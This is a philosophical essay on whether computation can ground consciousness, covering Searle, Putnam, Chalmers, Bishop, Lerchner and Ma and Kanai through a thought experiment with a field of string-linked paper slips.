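Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, defends that premise. Textbooks describe a computer as a device that manipulates 0s and 1s, but there are no literal 0s and 1s inside it. Engineers decide that one voltage will count as 0 and another as 1, and they could have used something other than voltages. Block describes logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and another writer mentions trained pigeons. Such different materials can all work because a computer only has to have states that somebody could treat as 0s and 1s. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect.

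Searle makes two claims on this basis. One is that anything complex enough runs every program. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he says, it is also running any program that a brain runs.

He also claims that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that nothing is a symbol, or a step in a program, just because of its physical properties. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it as one. In the same way, he says, we assign computations to physical things rather than discover them there.

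Searle cares more about symbols than about the wall. He thinks a stricter definition of computation, one that accounted for how program states cause one another, could probably rule out the claim that the wall is running WordStar, but that symbols would still depend on an observer. He wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, and he allowed that somebody might, so he stops short of denying that the brain is a computer.

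Searle also doesn't explain how to find WordStar in a wall. Putnam had already given a more exact argument, which applies directly to the mapped field.

### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. One of the simplest alternates between two states, A and B.

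Suppose we observe the mapped field at four moments. Its total state at each moment includes the exact position, temperature and dampness of every slip. Call these four states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, and suppose they are all different.

1. Define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃", and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄".
2. The field goes through *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄, so it goes through A, B, A, B.
3. Each time the field was in A, it was in B at the next moment, and when it was in B with a moment still to come, it was next in A.
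4. So during this period the field followed the automaton's rule.

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. We work out the states *q*₁ to *q*ₙ that it would go through over *n* steps, and match each total state *s*ᵢ of the field to *q*ᵢ. If an automaton state recurs, we join the total states matched to it with "or". No total state occurs twice, so none has to stand for two automaton states, and the field goes through the whole series. To find a second of the dreamer's thought in the slips, we treat each overall pattern of firing in her brain as a single state and write a key with a thousand entries.

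The general proof needs several assumptions:

- *The total states never repeat.* If *s*₁ and *s*₂ were the same, the field would have been in A and B at once. Putnam argues that an ordinary system never returns to exactly the same total state, because light and gravity from natural clocks keep affecting it.
- *Physical change is continuous.* Putnam uses this to argue that A causes B and doesn't just come before it. Someone who knew that the system was in A, and knew the conditions at its boundary, could work out its total state. Given the later conditions at the boundary, they could also work out what it would do next.
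- *Any collection of total states can count as one state*, however little its members have in common.
- *The rule only has to hold for the changes that actually take place.*

If the proof succeeds, functionalism implies that rocks are conscious. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out that a single human brain would also implement infinitely many organisations, each belonging to a different mind. Functionalism could not then explain why the dreamer has a toothache rather than some other experience.

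### What the field would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects to the last assumption, because saying that A leads to B in an automaton means that B *would* follow whenever the system was in A, however it got there. Collections of states such as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" may seem unnatural, but he doesn't object to them, since he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

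The mapped field fails this test even for the changes that took place. If a slightly different gust had blown just after the first moment, *s*₁ would have led to something other than *s*₂, perhaps to a state with no entry in the key. Putnam's argument that A causes B doesn't help, because it takes for granted the conditions at the boundary during the next period, including the gusts. The field also fails for changes that didn't take place. The automaton may have two more states, C and D, with a rule that C leads to D. Putnam's key covers only one run of the automaton, so if C never came up in that run, the key doesn't include it, and there is no reason to think anything in the field would behave as C should.

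In reply to a similar criticism, Putnam said that such counterfactuals are vague because they depend on which imaginary situation is most like the real one. Chalmers answers that his counterfactuals are more like laws of nature. They have to hold in all, or nearly all, of the situations in which the system is in state A, whether or not those situations are like the real one.

He then shows that Putnam could easily repair the proof. Suppose the field contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever it is set. While the dial is at 1, we count the clock's successive readings as states A, B, A, B, and so on. If the dial were at 2, we would count them as C, D, C, D. The wind doesn't affect the clock, so A would lead to B in any weather, and if the dial had been at 2, C would have led to D. With enough dial settings, and a clock that never runs out of new readings, the field implements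 every automaton that has no input. Most physical systems probably contain something that can serve as a clock, such as a radioactive material, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

Chalmers accepts this result but says that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, so the automaton has no more structure than a few lines of states, perhaps ending in loops. A videotape of somebody's life also goes through a single line of states without being a mind.

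### Adding inputs

What an automaton with inputs does next depends on both its present state and the input it receives. For example, a dream of a toothache may continue if the bedroom stays quiet and end if a window bangs. Putnam agreed that a rock can't implement an automaton like this, because the rock gives the wrong responses. But he claimed that any system with the right responses would implement it, whatever went on inside. Mainstream functionalism would then be no different from the input-output version, since even Blockhead, who looks up all his behaviour in a workbook, would have the organisation of a brain.

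Again, Putnam's key covers only what happened, so it doesn't specify how the system's inner states would have changed if the inputs had been different. This too can be repaired, as Chalmers himself shows. If the system has a dial and also keeps a complete record of its inputs, each possible history of inputs would leave it in a different physical state. We can then pair that state with the one the automaton would have reached after the same inputs.

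This has silly consequences. One machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we gave the first machine a notebook and a dial, it would count as doing all the checking that the second does. Likewise, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mind, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers concludes that we shouldn't describe a mind as going through states that have no parts.

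### Three slips and eight transitions

He proposes a *combinatorial state automaton*, whose overall state is a list of the states of its parts. A rule specifies how each part's next state depends on the current states of the parts and on any inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rule requires.

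A network of three slips shows how much this requires. Strings run from R to P, from P to Q, and from both P and Q to R. P and Q have *k* = 1, and R has *k* = 2. So P flips if R has just flipped, Q flips if P has just flipped, and R flips if both P and Q have just flipped. We can write the state of the slips in the order P, Q, R, with 1 for a slip that flips and 0 for one that stays down. If the slips start at 101, they go through 110, 011 and 100 over the next three moments.

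| Slips now | Slips at the next step | Does this change occur in the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | No |
| 001 | 100 | No |
| 010 | 000 | No |
| 011 | 100 | Yes |
| 100 | 010 | No |
| 101 | 110 | Yes |
| 110 | 011 | Yes |
| 111 | 111 | No |

Only three of the eight changes occur, but the slips implement the automaton only if all eight rows are true of them. The strings make all eight true. For example, if the slips had started at 111, every slip would have had enough taut strings, so all three would have kept flipping.

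Now suppose the slips are loose, as they are in the mapped field. A clever observer may still be able to match the run while treating each slip as a separate part. Suppose the slips are drying in the sun, each at its own steady rate, and the observer reads them by how damp they are and not by whether they flip. She writes a separate key for each one:

| | Wet | Damp | Nearly dry | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
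| P counts as | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q counts as | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R counts as | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns, read from left to right, give 101, 110, 011 and 100, as in the wired version. But if R had been damp at the start while P and Q were wet, the slips would have counted as 100, which should lead to 010. Instead, P and Q would have become damp and R nearly dry, giving 111.

No other key of this kind will work either. The rule requires P to count as 1 at the next step if R counts as 1 now, and as 0 if R counts as 0. But P dries the same way whatever condition R is in, so a single condition of P would have to count as both 1 and 0. Chalmers makes the same point more generally when he says that the parts of the state must be able to vary independently. An observer can't make one slip depend on another by changing how she reads them.

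### Which false implementations survive

These conditions exclude less than they should, since every object still implements a one-state automaton and most implement some two-state automaton. This does no harm, because nobody thinks automata that simple describe a conscious experience such as a toothache.

A system also passes if every part keeps a record of the whole system's history, so that each part's condition reveals what all the others were doing. A key can then assign the right next state to each part, even for combinations that never occur. But each part has to copy the records of all the others at every step. With three parts, the records triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. With 86 billion slips, within eight steps, or eight milliseconds of the dream, each record would contain more marks than there are atoms in the observable universe.

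Nobody will ever come across such a system, but Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary one shouldn't count as implementing the automaton. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each change of state, or requiring that the recorded information affect what happens, but he doesn't work out either idea. An imaginary counterexample may prove little against functionalists who, like Chalmers, believe that organisation produces experience only because of the laws of nature. It matters more to functionalists who think that having a toothache consists in having the right organisation.

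The conditions may also be too strict, because they require each part to have a fixed region, and ordinary computers often keep the same item in different places at different times. But if the parts could overlap in any way, the list would amount to a single overall state, and Putnam's argument would work again. Chalmers leaves open how far the requirement can be relaxed.

### Symbols and causes

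Searle's wall almost certainly isn't running WordStar. It may go through a series of states that an observer could pair with the program's, but its molecules don't depend on one another in the way the program requires.

Searle's claim about symbols is harder to refute, but functionalists may not need to refute it. He agrees that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a computer program, and only denies that the pattern is a computation before someone interprets it. A functionalist can grant this and still say that toothaches depend on the pattern. In the wired version of the three slips, P flips because R has flipped, and it would do so even if nobody had ever treated slips as symbols. If the builder decided that a taut string means "false" instead of "true", the same catches would still open.

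Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, agrees with much of Searle's claim but still favours a computational approach to the brain. He thinks anything can be viewed as a computer, so being one is a matter of perspective. But he thinks there is still something to discover, since what a brain represents may not depend on an observer even if what a desktop computer represents does. In a later book, *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he argues that computing systems must have semantic properties, meaning roughly that their states are about something, and that rocks don't compute because they have no such properties. This would also exclude the mapped field, but a functionalist who adopted it would have to explain why a toothache should depend on what the slips are about.

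Searle also argues that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the machine that runs it, and so can't explain how a brain produces a mind. He points out that a word processor imitates a typewriter, but typewriters don't work by running word processors. He is right that a program adds no force to the machine. But a wheel rolls because it is round, and its roundness adds no force to those in the wood. If pain depends on organisation as rolling depends on shape, it doesn't matter that the program adds no force. Searle thinks that pain is more like digestion, which needs particular chemicals. He may be right, but then his objection is that string and paper are the wrong material, which doesn't depend on whether computation exists only for an observer.

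### Bishop's robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to revive Putnam's argument. He thinks a conscious machine's experiences during a given period depend on the states it goes through in that period, and that what it would have done in other circumstances is irrelevant. So he doesn't need to show that a rock implements a whole automaton.

He begins with a simple machine from a 1950 paper by Alan Turing. A wheel moves through three positions, one each second, unless somebody applies a brake, and a lamp lights if the wheel stops in a certain position. A diagram of the machine has branches because the brake may be on or off. But if we know that the brake will stay off for the next seven seconds, the machine can go through only one series of states. The mileage counter in a car also goes through a fixed series of states, so we can write a key that matches its states to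 the machine's.

His main argument concerns a robot:

1. Robot R1 has the same detailed organisation as a conscious being. For a fixed period it looks at a red square, and it sees bright red.
2. Wherever R1's program could have branched in response to a different input, we delete the branch that it doesn't take. We repeat this until we have R2, which can follow only one series of steps.
3. If R2 saw nothing, the red would have to fade or vanish somewhere in between.
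4. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking steps that neither of them takes.
5. So R2 sees red too.
6. With the right key, any open system goes through the same series of states as R2.
7. So if R1 is conscious, every open system is conscious.

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop calls the resulting minds "pixies" and argues that computing can't produce experience, because if it did, every rock would contain them. Bishop returned to the argument some years later in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (2009).

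Bishop borrowed the series of robots from Chalmers's argument about fading qualia, and discussed it with Chalmers at conferences in 2000 and 2001. Bishop reports that Chalmers answered that R1 is sensitive to its input, while R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". In the original series, surgeons replaced neurons with silicon but never changed how the parts affected one another. Bishop's deletions do change that organisation, so a functionalist can say that the experience fades for that reason.

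Bishop replies by imagining damage to the link between R1's camera and its frame store, the memory that holds the latest image. The store keeps holding a red square whatever is in front of the robot. R1 will always report red, just as R2 does, but its program is running normally on the same data as before, so its experience shouldn't change. He concludes that being insensitive to input makes no difference to experience.

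This reply fails because the damage cuts off the robot's eye but leaves the organisation behind it intact. If the frame store had become stuck on blue, R1's program would have responded differently, whereas R2 has nothing left that could respond. Chalmers makes a similar point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Her brain receives very little input, but it would still respond if somebody stimulated her optic nerve or visual cortex.

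Step 4 is still awkward for Chalmers, for the same reason that Maudlin's idle machinery was awkward. Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing, objected to Bishop that a machine doesn't recognise a word just by going through certain states, since it must also be able to reject other words. Bishop replied that seeing red may not require a similar ability, even if recognising a word does. That seems fair, because recognising a word is an ability, whereas seeing red is an event, like having a toothache.

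A functionalist who shares this worry can accept that R2 sees red but reject the move from R2 to every open system. If the deletions remove only idle parts, R2's remaining parts still change one another, like the slips in the pruned field. The states that the key pairs up in a rock may have parts that don't affect one another in this way. If the deletions go further and replace a part that checks the frame store with one that acts regardless of the store's contents, they remove something R1 was using, so step 4 is false. In both cases, Bishop needs a further argument to extend his conclusion from robots to rocks.

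### Whether the key does the computing

A simpler response to the mapped field is that whoever wrote the key did all the computing. Douglas Hofstadter objected that an observer can write such a key only after she knows which states the program went through. Bishop answers that the timing is irrelevant. If we ran a conscious robot a second time on the same input, we would know in advance what it would do, but that wouldn't make it unconscious. He also points out that we need a key to read 5 volts in a computer as "true", too.

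In a forum debate on the same question, David Manheim observes in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* that with a suitable key, even the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on "implement" any program. The key pairs the first number with the program's first step, the second with the second, and so on. But this key is only a list of the steps, and somebody had to run the program to write it. For a real computer, the key is simple compared with the program, and we can work out the key without running the program first. Manheim therefore concludes that the rock and the numbers do nothing, and that the computation took place wherever the list came from.

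One commenter replied that a key to the movements of popcorn doesn't make any popcorn move, whereas the man in Searle's Chinese room follows the instructions in his book. If going through states that *could* be paired with a brain's were enough for consciousness, the popcorn would be conscious even if nobody ever wrote the key. A functionalist also can't say that writing the key brings the mind into existence, because brains were conscious long before anyone wrote a key for one.

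Both seem to be partly right. If the observer made the key by recording the dreamer's brain, then the dreamer's brain did the computing and had the toothache, and the slips contributed nothing. But this only explains where the key came from. It doesn't show that the slips aren't in pain, because Putnam's argument concerns pairings that exist whether or not anyone writes them down. To show that the slips aren't in pain, a functionalist has to identify a fault in the pairing itself.

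A pairing can be very detailed without being faulty. The wired field's key, which pairs each slip with a neuron and each flip with a firing, is long but never needs changing. The mapped field's key needs a new entry for every step, so an hour and a half of dreaming takes 5.4 million entries, each describing the whole brain. Another commenter in the same debate suggests a way to measure the difference, using a sandstorm and the brain of someone meditating. We find the shortest program that could print a record of the brain from a record of the sand, and divide its length by that of the shortest program that could print the brain's record without the sand's. If the result is near 1, the sand has contributed almost nothing. The commenter worries that we would first have to choose a way of writing the two records, and that the best choice may depend on what people find easy to read. *A Perspective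 on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for a procedure to identify which automata a system "naturally" implements.

But a short key can't be enough for real computing. In the chance field, the slips happen to flip in the same order as in the wired field, so the same key works for both. By the commenter's measure, the chance field would therefore count as computing as much as the wired field does, although none of its slips affects the others. An elaborate key is a sign that the right causes are missing, and it is their absence that keeps a system from computing.

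### Applying the conditions to the fields

The wired field meets Chalmers's conditions. The builder can write its key before the wind starts. Each neuron has its own slip or patch of slips, and each adjustable connection its own sliding knot. The strings, catches and knots determine what would follow from any pattern of flips, including the vast majority that never occur. The field also handles inputs, since a pull on a slip at its edge would spread through the network as a signal from the dreamer's ear would spread through her brain. A hurricane would disrupt the network, but Chalmers allows for exceptions in extraordinary surroundings.

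None of this requires an observer. If the builder died and everybody forgot what the field was for, the strings would keep opening the same catches. So this objection doesn't refute the premise that if computational functionalism is true, the wired field is conscious.

The mapped field fails all the conditions. A different gust would have made the key useless, pulling one slip wouldn't affect the next, and no slip's behaviour depends on the other slips in the way a neuron's depends on other neurons. The field may well contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial, but that only lets it implement automata too simple to describe a mind. Some functionalists think unused connections can't matter to a toothache, so they require only that the slips make one another flip while the toothache lasts. The field fails this weaker test too, because loose slips don't make one another flip.

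Functionalists can therefore deny that the mapped field is in pain without having to say the same about the wired field or the brain. But they haven't shown that the strings perform only one computation. The same slip computes AND if a taut string means "true" and OR if a slack string does, and Chalmers's conditions allow both descriptions.

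## Computations that belong to the system itself

The table shows the AND and OR readings of the slip whose catch opens only when both incoming strings are taut. Each row describes one physical event under both readings.

| First string | Second string | Outgoing string | With taut as 1 | With slack as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slack | slack | slack | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| taut | slack | slack | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
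| slack | taut | slack | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| taut | taut | taut | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Both readings are simple and hold whatever the strings do, and the builder could have written down either one before the wind started. Neither needs a contrived key like the one for the mapped field. This lets a critic bring back a milder form of his objection. He can argue that the physical facts don't settle whether the slip computes AND or OR, so they don't settle which computation the whole field performs, and a toothache can't depend on something the facts leave unsettled.

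### What the labels can't change

We could even use a different convention for each string, so that 1 means taut for one and slack for another. With two strings going in and one coming out, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conventions, and the slip computes a different function under each. For example, if 1 means slack for the second incoming string and taut for the other two, the slip computes "the first but not the second".

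But two inputs allow sixteen functions, and no choice of labels produces the other eight. However we label the strings, one of the four combinations has one effect and the remaining three have the opposite effect. "One or the other but not both" splits the combinations into two pairs, so a single slip can't compute it.

The same is true on a larger scale. Leaving the bolts aside, a slip with *n* strings that flips when at least *k* are taut will stay down when at least *n* − *k* + 1 are slack. If a slip has 3,500 strings and needs 100 taut ones to flip, swapping the labels throughout the field gives it a threshold of 3,401. If the labels are chosen separately for each of 86 billion slips, the number of possible descriptions has about 26 billion digits, and all of them describe the same catches opening in the same circumstances.

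A functionalist can say that a toothache depends only on what these descriptions have in common. He has to say this about brains anyway, because a patient's tooth would hurt just as much if a neurologist recorded a silent neuron as 1 and a firing one as 0, instead of the reverse.

### Two computations at once

Mark Sprevak (2010) used the AND/OR case to argue that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir's example is harder because it involves more than swapping names. His device runs on voltages, but a slip can work the same way. Suppose a slip can rise fully, halfway or not at all, and its outgoing string then pulls hard, lightly or not at all. The table shows how that pull depends on the two incoming strings.

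| | Second string: no pull | Second string: light | Second string: hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First string: no pull | no pull | light | light |
| First string: light | light | light | light |
| First string: hard | light | light | hard |

If a hard pull counts as 1 and anything less as 0, the slip computes AND. If any pull counts as 1 and no pull as 0, it computes OR. Renaming won't turn one description into the other, because a light pull counts the same as no pull in the first and the same as a hard pull in the second. Both descriptions are correct for all nine combinations, so the slip computes AND and OR at the same time.

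Shagrir uses the example to argue that the content of a system's states determines which of its computations explains what it does. This is plausible for a scientist studying vision, who needs to know which of a circuit's many regularities help an animal see. It is less plausible that having a toothache depends on anything singling out one computation. A functionalist can accept that the system really performs both computations, just as a heart both pumps blood and releases hormones.

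He then has to say which grouping matters. Suppose that one way of grouping the field's states gave it the organisation of a toothache, and another gave it the organisation of a pleasant dream. This is very unlikely by luck, since both sets of rules would have to hold for every pattern of flips. But if it did happen, he would have to accept that the same slips had both experiences, or find a rule for choosing between the groupings.

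### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that only an observer can do the grouping. He works at Google DeepMind, though the paper carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent his employer's position. It came out in March 2026, and within months at least five papers had responded to it, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness*. The argument goes roughly like this:

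1. The physical processes in brains and machines are continuous, whereas a computation moves between a finite number of distinct states.
2. Physics doesn't supply those states. Somebody has to treat a whole range of physical conditions as one symbol.
3. Doing this requires concepts, and only an agent that has experiences has concepts.
4. So nothing counts as a computation without an agent that has experiences.
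5. So computation can't be what produces experience in the first place.

Lerchner calls the agent a "mapmaker" and the grouping "alphabetization". In his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and computation comes last. He thinks functionalists get this order wrong when they say that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. The abstraction fallacy is treating a computational description as if it were a physical process.

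He agrees that matter can settle into stable states by itself, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts, but he denies that these states amount to an alphabet. When the voltage in a chip rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the chip changes physically but the computation doesn't, because somebody has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. He also imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. The series is a melody under one decoding key, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of stock prices under a third, and nothing about the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others.

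To support the third step, Lerchner says that we form a concept such as red by extracting what many experiences of red have in common. A program can sort data into clusters without having experiences, but he thinks a cluster is only a dense region in a space of numbers, not a concept that anybody has.

He also argues that better hardware wouldn't help. The hands of a clock move continuously, yet they show three o'clock only because somebody reads them that way. Cameras and motors don't help either, because an engineer has already calibrated the converter that turns a sensor's voltage into a number. So by his argument, it wouldn't help to make the field's strings elastic or connect the slips to a body.

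Lerchner allows that someone might build a conscious artificial system, but thinks it would owe its consciousness to its physical constitution and not to its program. So he can leave open whether the wired field is conscious, and only has to deny that copying a brain's computation is a reason to think it is.

### Who does the grouping?

The second step of this argument treats grouping states and naming them as the same thing. Suppose the spring on a catch gives way at 10 newtons. Pulls of 11 and 12 newtons both open the catch and turn the slip over, so no one has to decide that they belong together. Similarly, an engineer can count 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol because both have the same effect on the next transistor. If 4.0 volts had a different effect and she counted it as that symbol too, her description of the chip would be wrong.

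Lerchner could reply that the effects are never exactly the same. The pull of 12 newtons opens the catch slightly sooner, so somebody has to decide that the difference doesn't matter. But a slip that turns over a little early still pulls its strings taut within the same step, and the next slip responds as it would have anyway, so the difference dies out. In another machine it might grow until the whole pattern changed. Whether the difference dies out or grows depends on the machine, not on anybody's decision.

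The melody example can't show that grouping is arbitrary, because its different keys only rename the voltages. A row of slips that flip one after another could stand for a rising scale or a falling one. But if each slip flips only when the one before it does, holding down the third slip will keep the fourth down under either reading.

Critics have also challenged the third step. The LessWrong post *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* argues that the mapmaker must be part of the brain, so there is no obvious reason why other machinery couldn't do its work. The post also quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner "treats genuine concept possession as if it must already presuppose phenomenal consciousness", which risks settling the matter by definition. Bogdan seems right. If only conscious beings have "concepts" in Lerchner's sense, then the catch groups pulls without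 having a concept of anything.

The post is less convincing when it appeals to robots, whose computing changes the world whenever they close a gripper. Lerchner already accepts that machines have physical effects. He argues that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. A better reply is that neurons work the same way, since a neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. If this stopped pain from having effects in a machine, it would also stop pain from having effects in a person. A functionalist can say that pain is a large pattern of neuron firings or gate switches, and that it has effects because the events in the pattern do.

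### Structure that survives renaming

Ma and Kanai (2026) give the most developed reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree with Lerchner that labels depend on observers and that consciousness can't depend on labels, but they deny that all computational structure consists of labels. They propose that if consciousness is computational, the relevant structure must meet two criteria.

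The first requirement is that the structure must stay the same under any renaming that doesn't change the system's behaviour. They compare such a structure to a triangle drawn on a graph. If we swap the axes, the coordinates of the triangle's corners change but its angles don't. By contrast, one side of a coin is "heads" only by convention.

The second is that the system's parts must constrain one another, and if someone changes one part and lets the system run on, the results must follow the pattern the structure predicts. A recording of the system would fail this test, since changing one moment in a recording has no effect on the next.

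"Computes AND" fails the renaming criterion, because it is true of the slip under one set of labels and false under another. "Responds differently to exactly one of the four combinations" meets it. But a single slip with two strings doesn't meet the second criterion, because the slip doesn't act back on the strings. Ma and Kanai similarly reject a strip of two metals that bends when heated, because it has only one variable and so no parts that constrain each other. Two slips that pull on each other would meet the second criterion, but only minimally, as simple networks do.

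*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by the same two researchers, gives a mathematical way of finding a system's states without relying on labels. Let *δ* be the rule that takes a system from one state to the next when it receives an input, and let *o* be the rule that gives its output in each state. If the system starts in state *x* and receives a series of inputs *w*, its output at the end is

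*b*ₓ(*w*) = *o*(*δ*\*(*x*, *w*)),

where *δ*\* means applying *δ* once for each input in the series. Two states *x* and *y* count as the same if *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every possible series *w*. In other words, they are the same if nothing that could happen to the system would ever reveal a difference in its output.

An ordinary slip's input is which strings are taut, and its output is whether its own string is taut. Mud on the slip doesn't create an extra state, provided it isn't heavy enough to interfere, because a muddy slip that has just flipped will respond to every future series of pulls exactly as a clean one that has just flipped would. A slip that has flipped and one that has stayed down are in different states, because their outputs already differ: only the flipped one is pulling its string taut. The ordinary slip therefore has two states, regardless of how anyone labels them.

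How we group the slip's three positions depends on what the slip is connected to. If its string runs to a catch that opens only for a hard pull, then a light pull has the same effect as no pull, so the two count as one state and we get the AND grouping. If the catch opens for any pull, we get the OR grouping. If the slip pulls on catches of both kinds, all three positions have different effects, so we have to keep them separate.

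Ma and Kanai find a similar idea in Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation, which says that a computer is a mechanism that handles "vehicles" according to rules. The vehicles can be made of anything, as long as they differ from one another in the right way, so taut and slack strings could serve as well as high and low voltages. We can choose which vehicle to call 0 and which to call 1, but the way the mechanism processes physical states determines which states belong to the same vehicle.

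Counting states by their effect on the output has a serious drawback, because it ignores how the system produces that output. Blockhead's workbook would come out as equivalent to a brain, and so would an unrolled network, such as the row of fields in which every string runs forwards. Kanai and Ma therefore extend the method to include interventions on a system's internal parts and the effects of those interventions on its other parts. They also separate four relations that people often confuse:

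| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's | The mapped field, read with its key |
| Implementation | Some pairing of physical and computational states follows the computation's rules across the relevant inputs and disturbances | A clock and dial, with an observer who groups the readings |
| Intrinsic realisation | The same, and each group of physical states is a distinction that makes a difference within the system | The wired field, with its taut and slack strings |
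| Duplication | The relevant physical constitution as well as the organisation | A copy of a brain in living tissue |

The clock and dial come from Chalmers's repair of Putnam's proof. Nothing in the clock responds in the same way to the first and third readings, so that grouping comes from the observer. But a catch does respond in the same way to every pull above 10 newtons.

Kanai and Ma conclude that if conscious properties depend only on intrinsic organisation, any system that realises that organisation has them. This resembles Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, but it is conditional.

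### Purposes and forms

Piccinini also requires that a computing mechanism have the function of computing, which he explains by the mechanism's contribution to the goals of organisms. This lets him say that a broken calculator has made a mistake, when it might otherwise count as correctly computing some peculiar function. But it creates a difficulty for any theory that bases pain on computation in his sense. The field's only purpose comes from its builder. If everybody forgot what it was for, it might lose its function and so stop computing in his sense. The theory would then imply that any toothache the field had would end because people forgot its purpose, which is implausible.

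Feser thinks that computation requires purposes and that modern physics can't supply them. He thinks Searle's argument succeeds if nature contains only the causes that physics describes. He argues that computation can be objective only if we return to Aristotle's view that things have forms, which make them the kinds of things they are, and ends, towards which they naturally tend.

If a slip's catch rusts and sticks, the slip stays down even when both strings are taut. The physical causes explain why it stays down, but they don't determine whether it has failed to compute AND or has correctly computed a function whose output is always 0. An Aristotelian can say that a living heart with a faulty valve counts as failing because its natural end is to pump blood. On the same view, the slip has no natural end because it is an artefact, so it can make mistakes only by its builder's standards.

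This may well be the right account of mistakes, but a functionalist about pain doesn't need one. A toothache caused by a damaged nerve still hurts when the teeth are healthy, because what someone feels depends on what her neurons are actually doing, even if they are malfunctioning. Likewise, a rusty catch slightly changes the field's causal organisation, and any experience the field has may change with it, whether or not we call the change an error.

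### Does choosing a level bring the observer back?

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) place Lerchner in a long tradition. In 1933 Alfred Korzybski wrote that the map is not the territory. Searle distinguished simulating a storm from producing one, and Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores described computation as a social practice. Luciano Floridi argued that we can describe the same system at several levels, each of which selects only some of its features. Bishop and Nasuto point out that Floridi's claim was about method, whereas Lerchner's is about what exists. They themselves think consciousness depends on physical processes with an organisation of their own, grounded in metabolism, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness.

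Bishop and Nasuto don't think the mechanistic account removes the observer. Somebody still has to decide where the system ends, which of its states to distinguish, and how to match them with the states of a computation. The physical facts alone don't settle these choices. David Kaplan and Carl Craver have proposed that the parts of a good model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this requirement limits what an observer can say, but that an observer is still needed.

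The philosopher Frances Egan and her critic Michael Kirchhoff have a similar disagreement. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan treats a computational model as an abstract description of a system's causal organisation. For example, a theory of vision may describe how cells detect edges by giving a mathematical function that smooths the brightness values in an image and finds where they change. Kirchhoff regards such models as idealised, and in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* he argues that she confuses the model with the system it describes. He may be right that no patch of cells computes exactly the function in the textbook, but the builder of the field copies what the cells do, including their departures from the model.

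Ma and Kanai accept that every scientific description depends on prior choices about the system's boundary, its variables and the possible interventions, and they don't claim that the system determines these choices. Their defence is that experiments can show such choices to be wrong, whereas no experiment can show that an arbitrary label is wrong. For example, if someone treats the colour of the slips as a variable and predicts that painting one red will make its neighbour flip, she can test the prediction and will find that it fails.

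Once someone has made these choices, Ma and Kanai think a mathematical rule can select the right level of detail. One candidate, which they take from Erik Hoel, is *effective information*, which measures how much a system's present state, set at random, reveals about what comes next. We can calculate it for the three-position slip by making all the combinations of incoming pulls equally likely. Of the nine combinations, one produces a hard pull, one produces no pull and seven produce a light pull:

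(1/9) log₂ 9 + (1/9) log₂ 9 + (7/9) log₂ (9/7) ≈ 0.99 bits.

For the AND grouping there are four combinations, of which one gives a different answer from the other three:

(1/4) log₂ 4 + (3/4) log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

The OR grouping also scores 0.81, so the rule ranks AND and OR equally, and it ranks the three-level description above both. More detail won't always raise the score. In a real field, gusts would blur small differences in a slip's height, and a description that ignored those differences could score higher.

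Integrated information theory has its own rule, which might give a different result from this one for the same field. Ma and Kanai say the choice between rules depends on what one takes consciousness to be. This doesn't make consciousness depend on an observer, as a critic may feel it does, because not knowing which rule is correct is different from making a rule correct by choosing it. We can describe water by its temperature or by the motion of its molecules, but our choice doesn't affect whether it scalds anybody. Similarly, if a law of nature connects toothaches with organisation at a certain level, it does so whether or not anyone has discovered that level.

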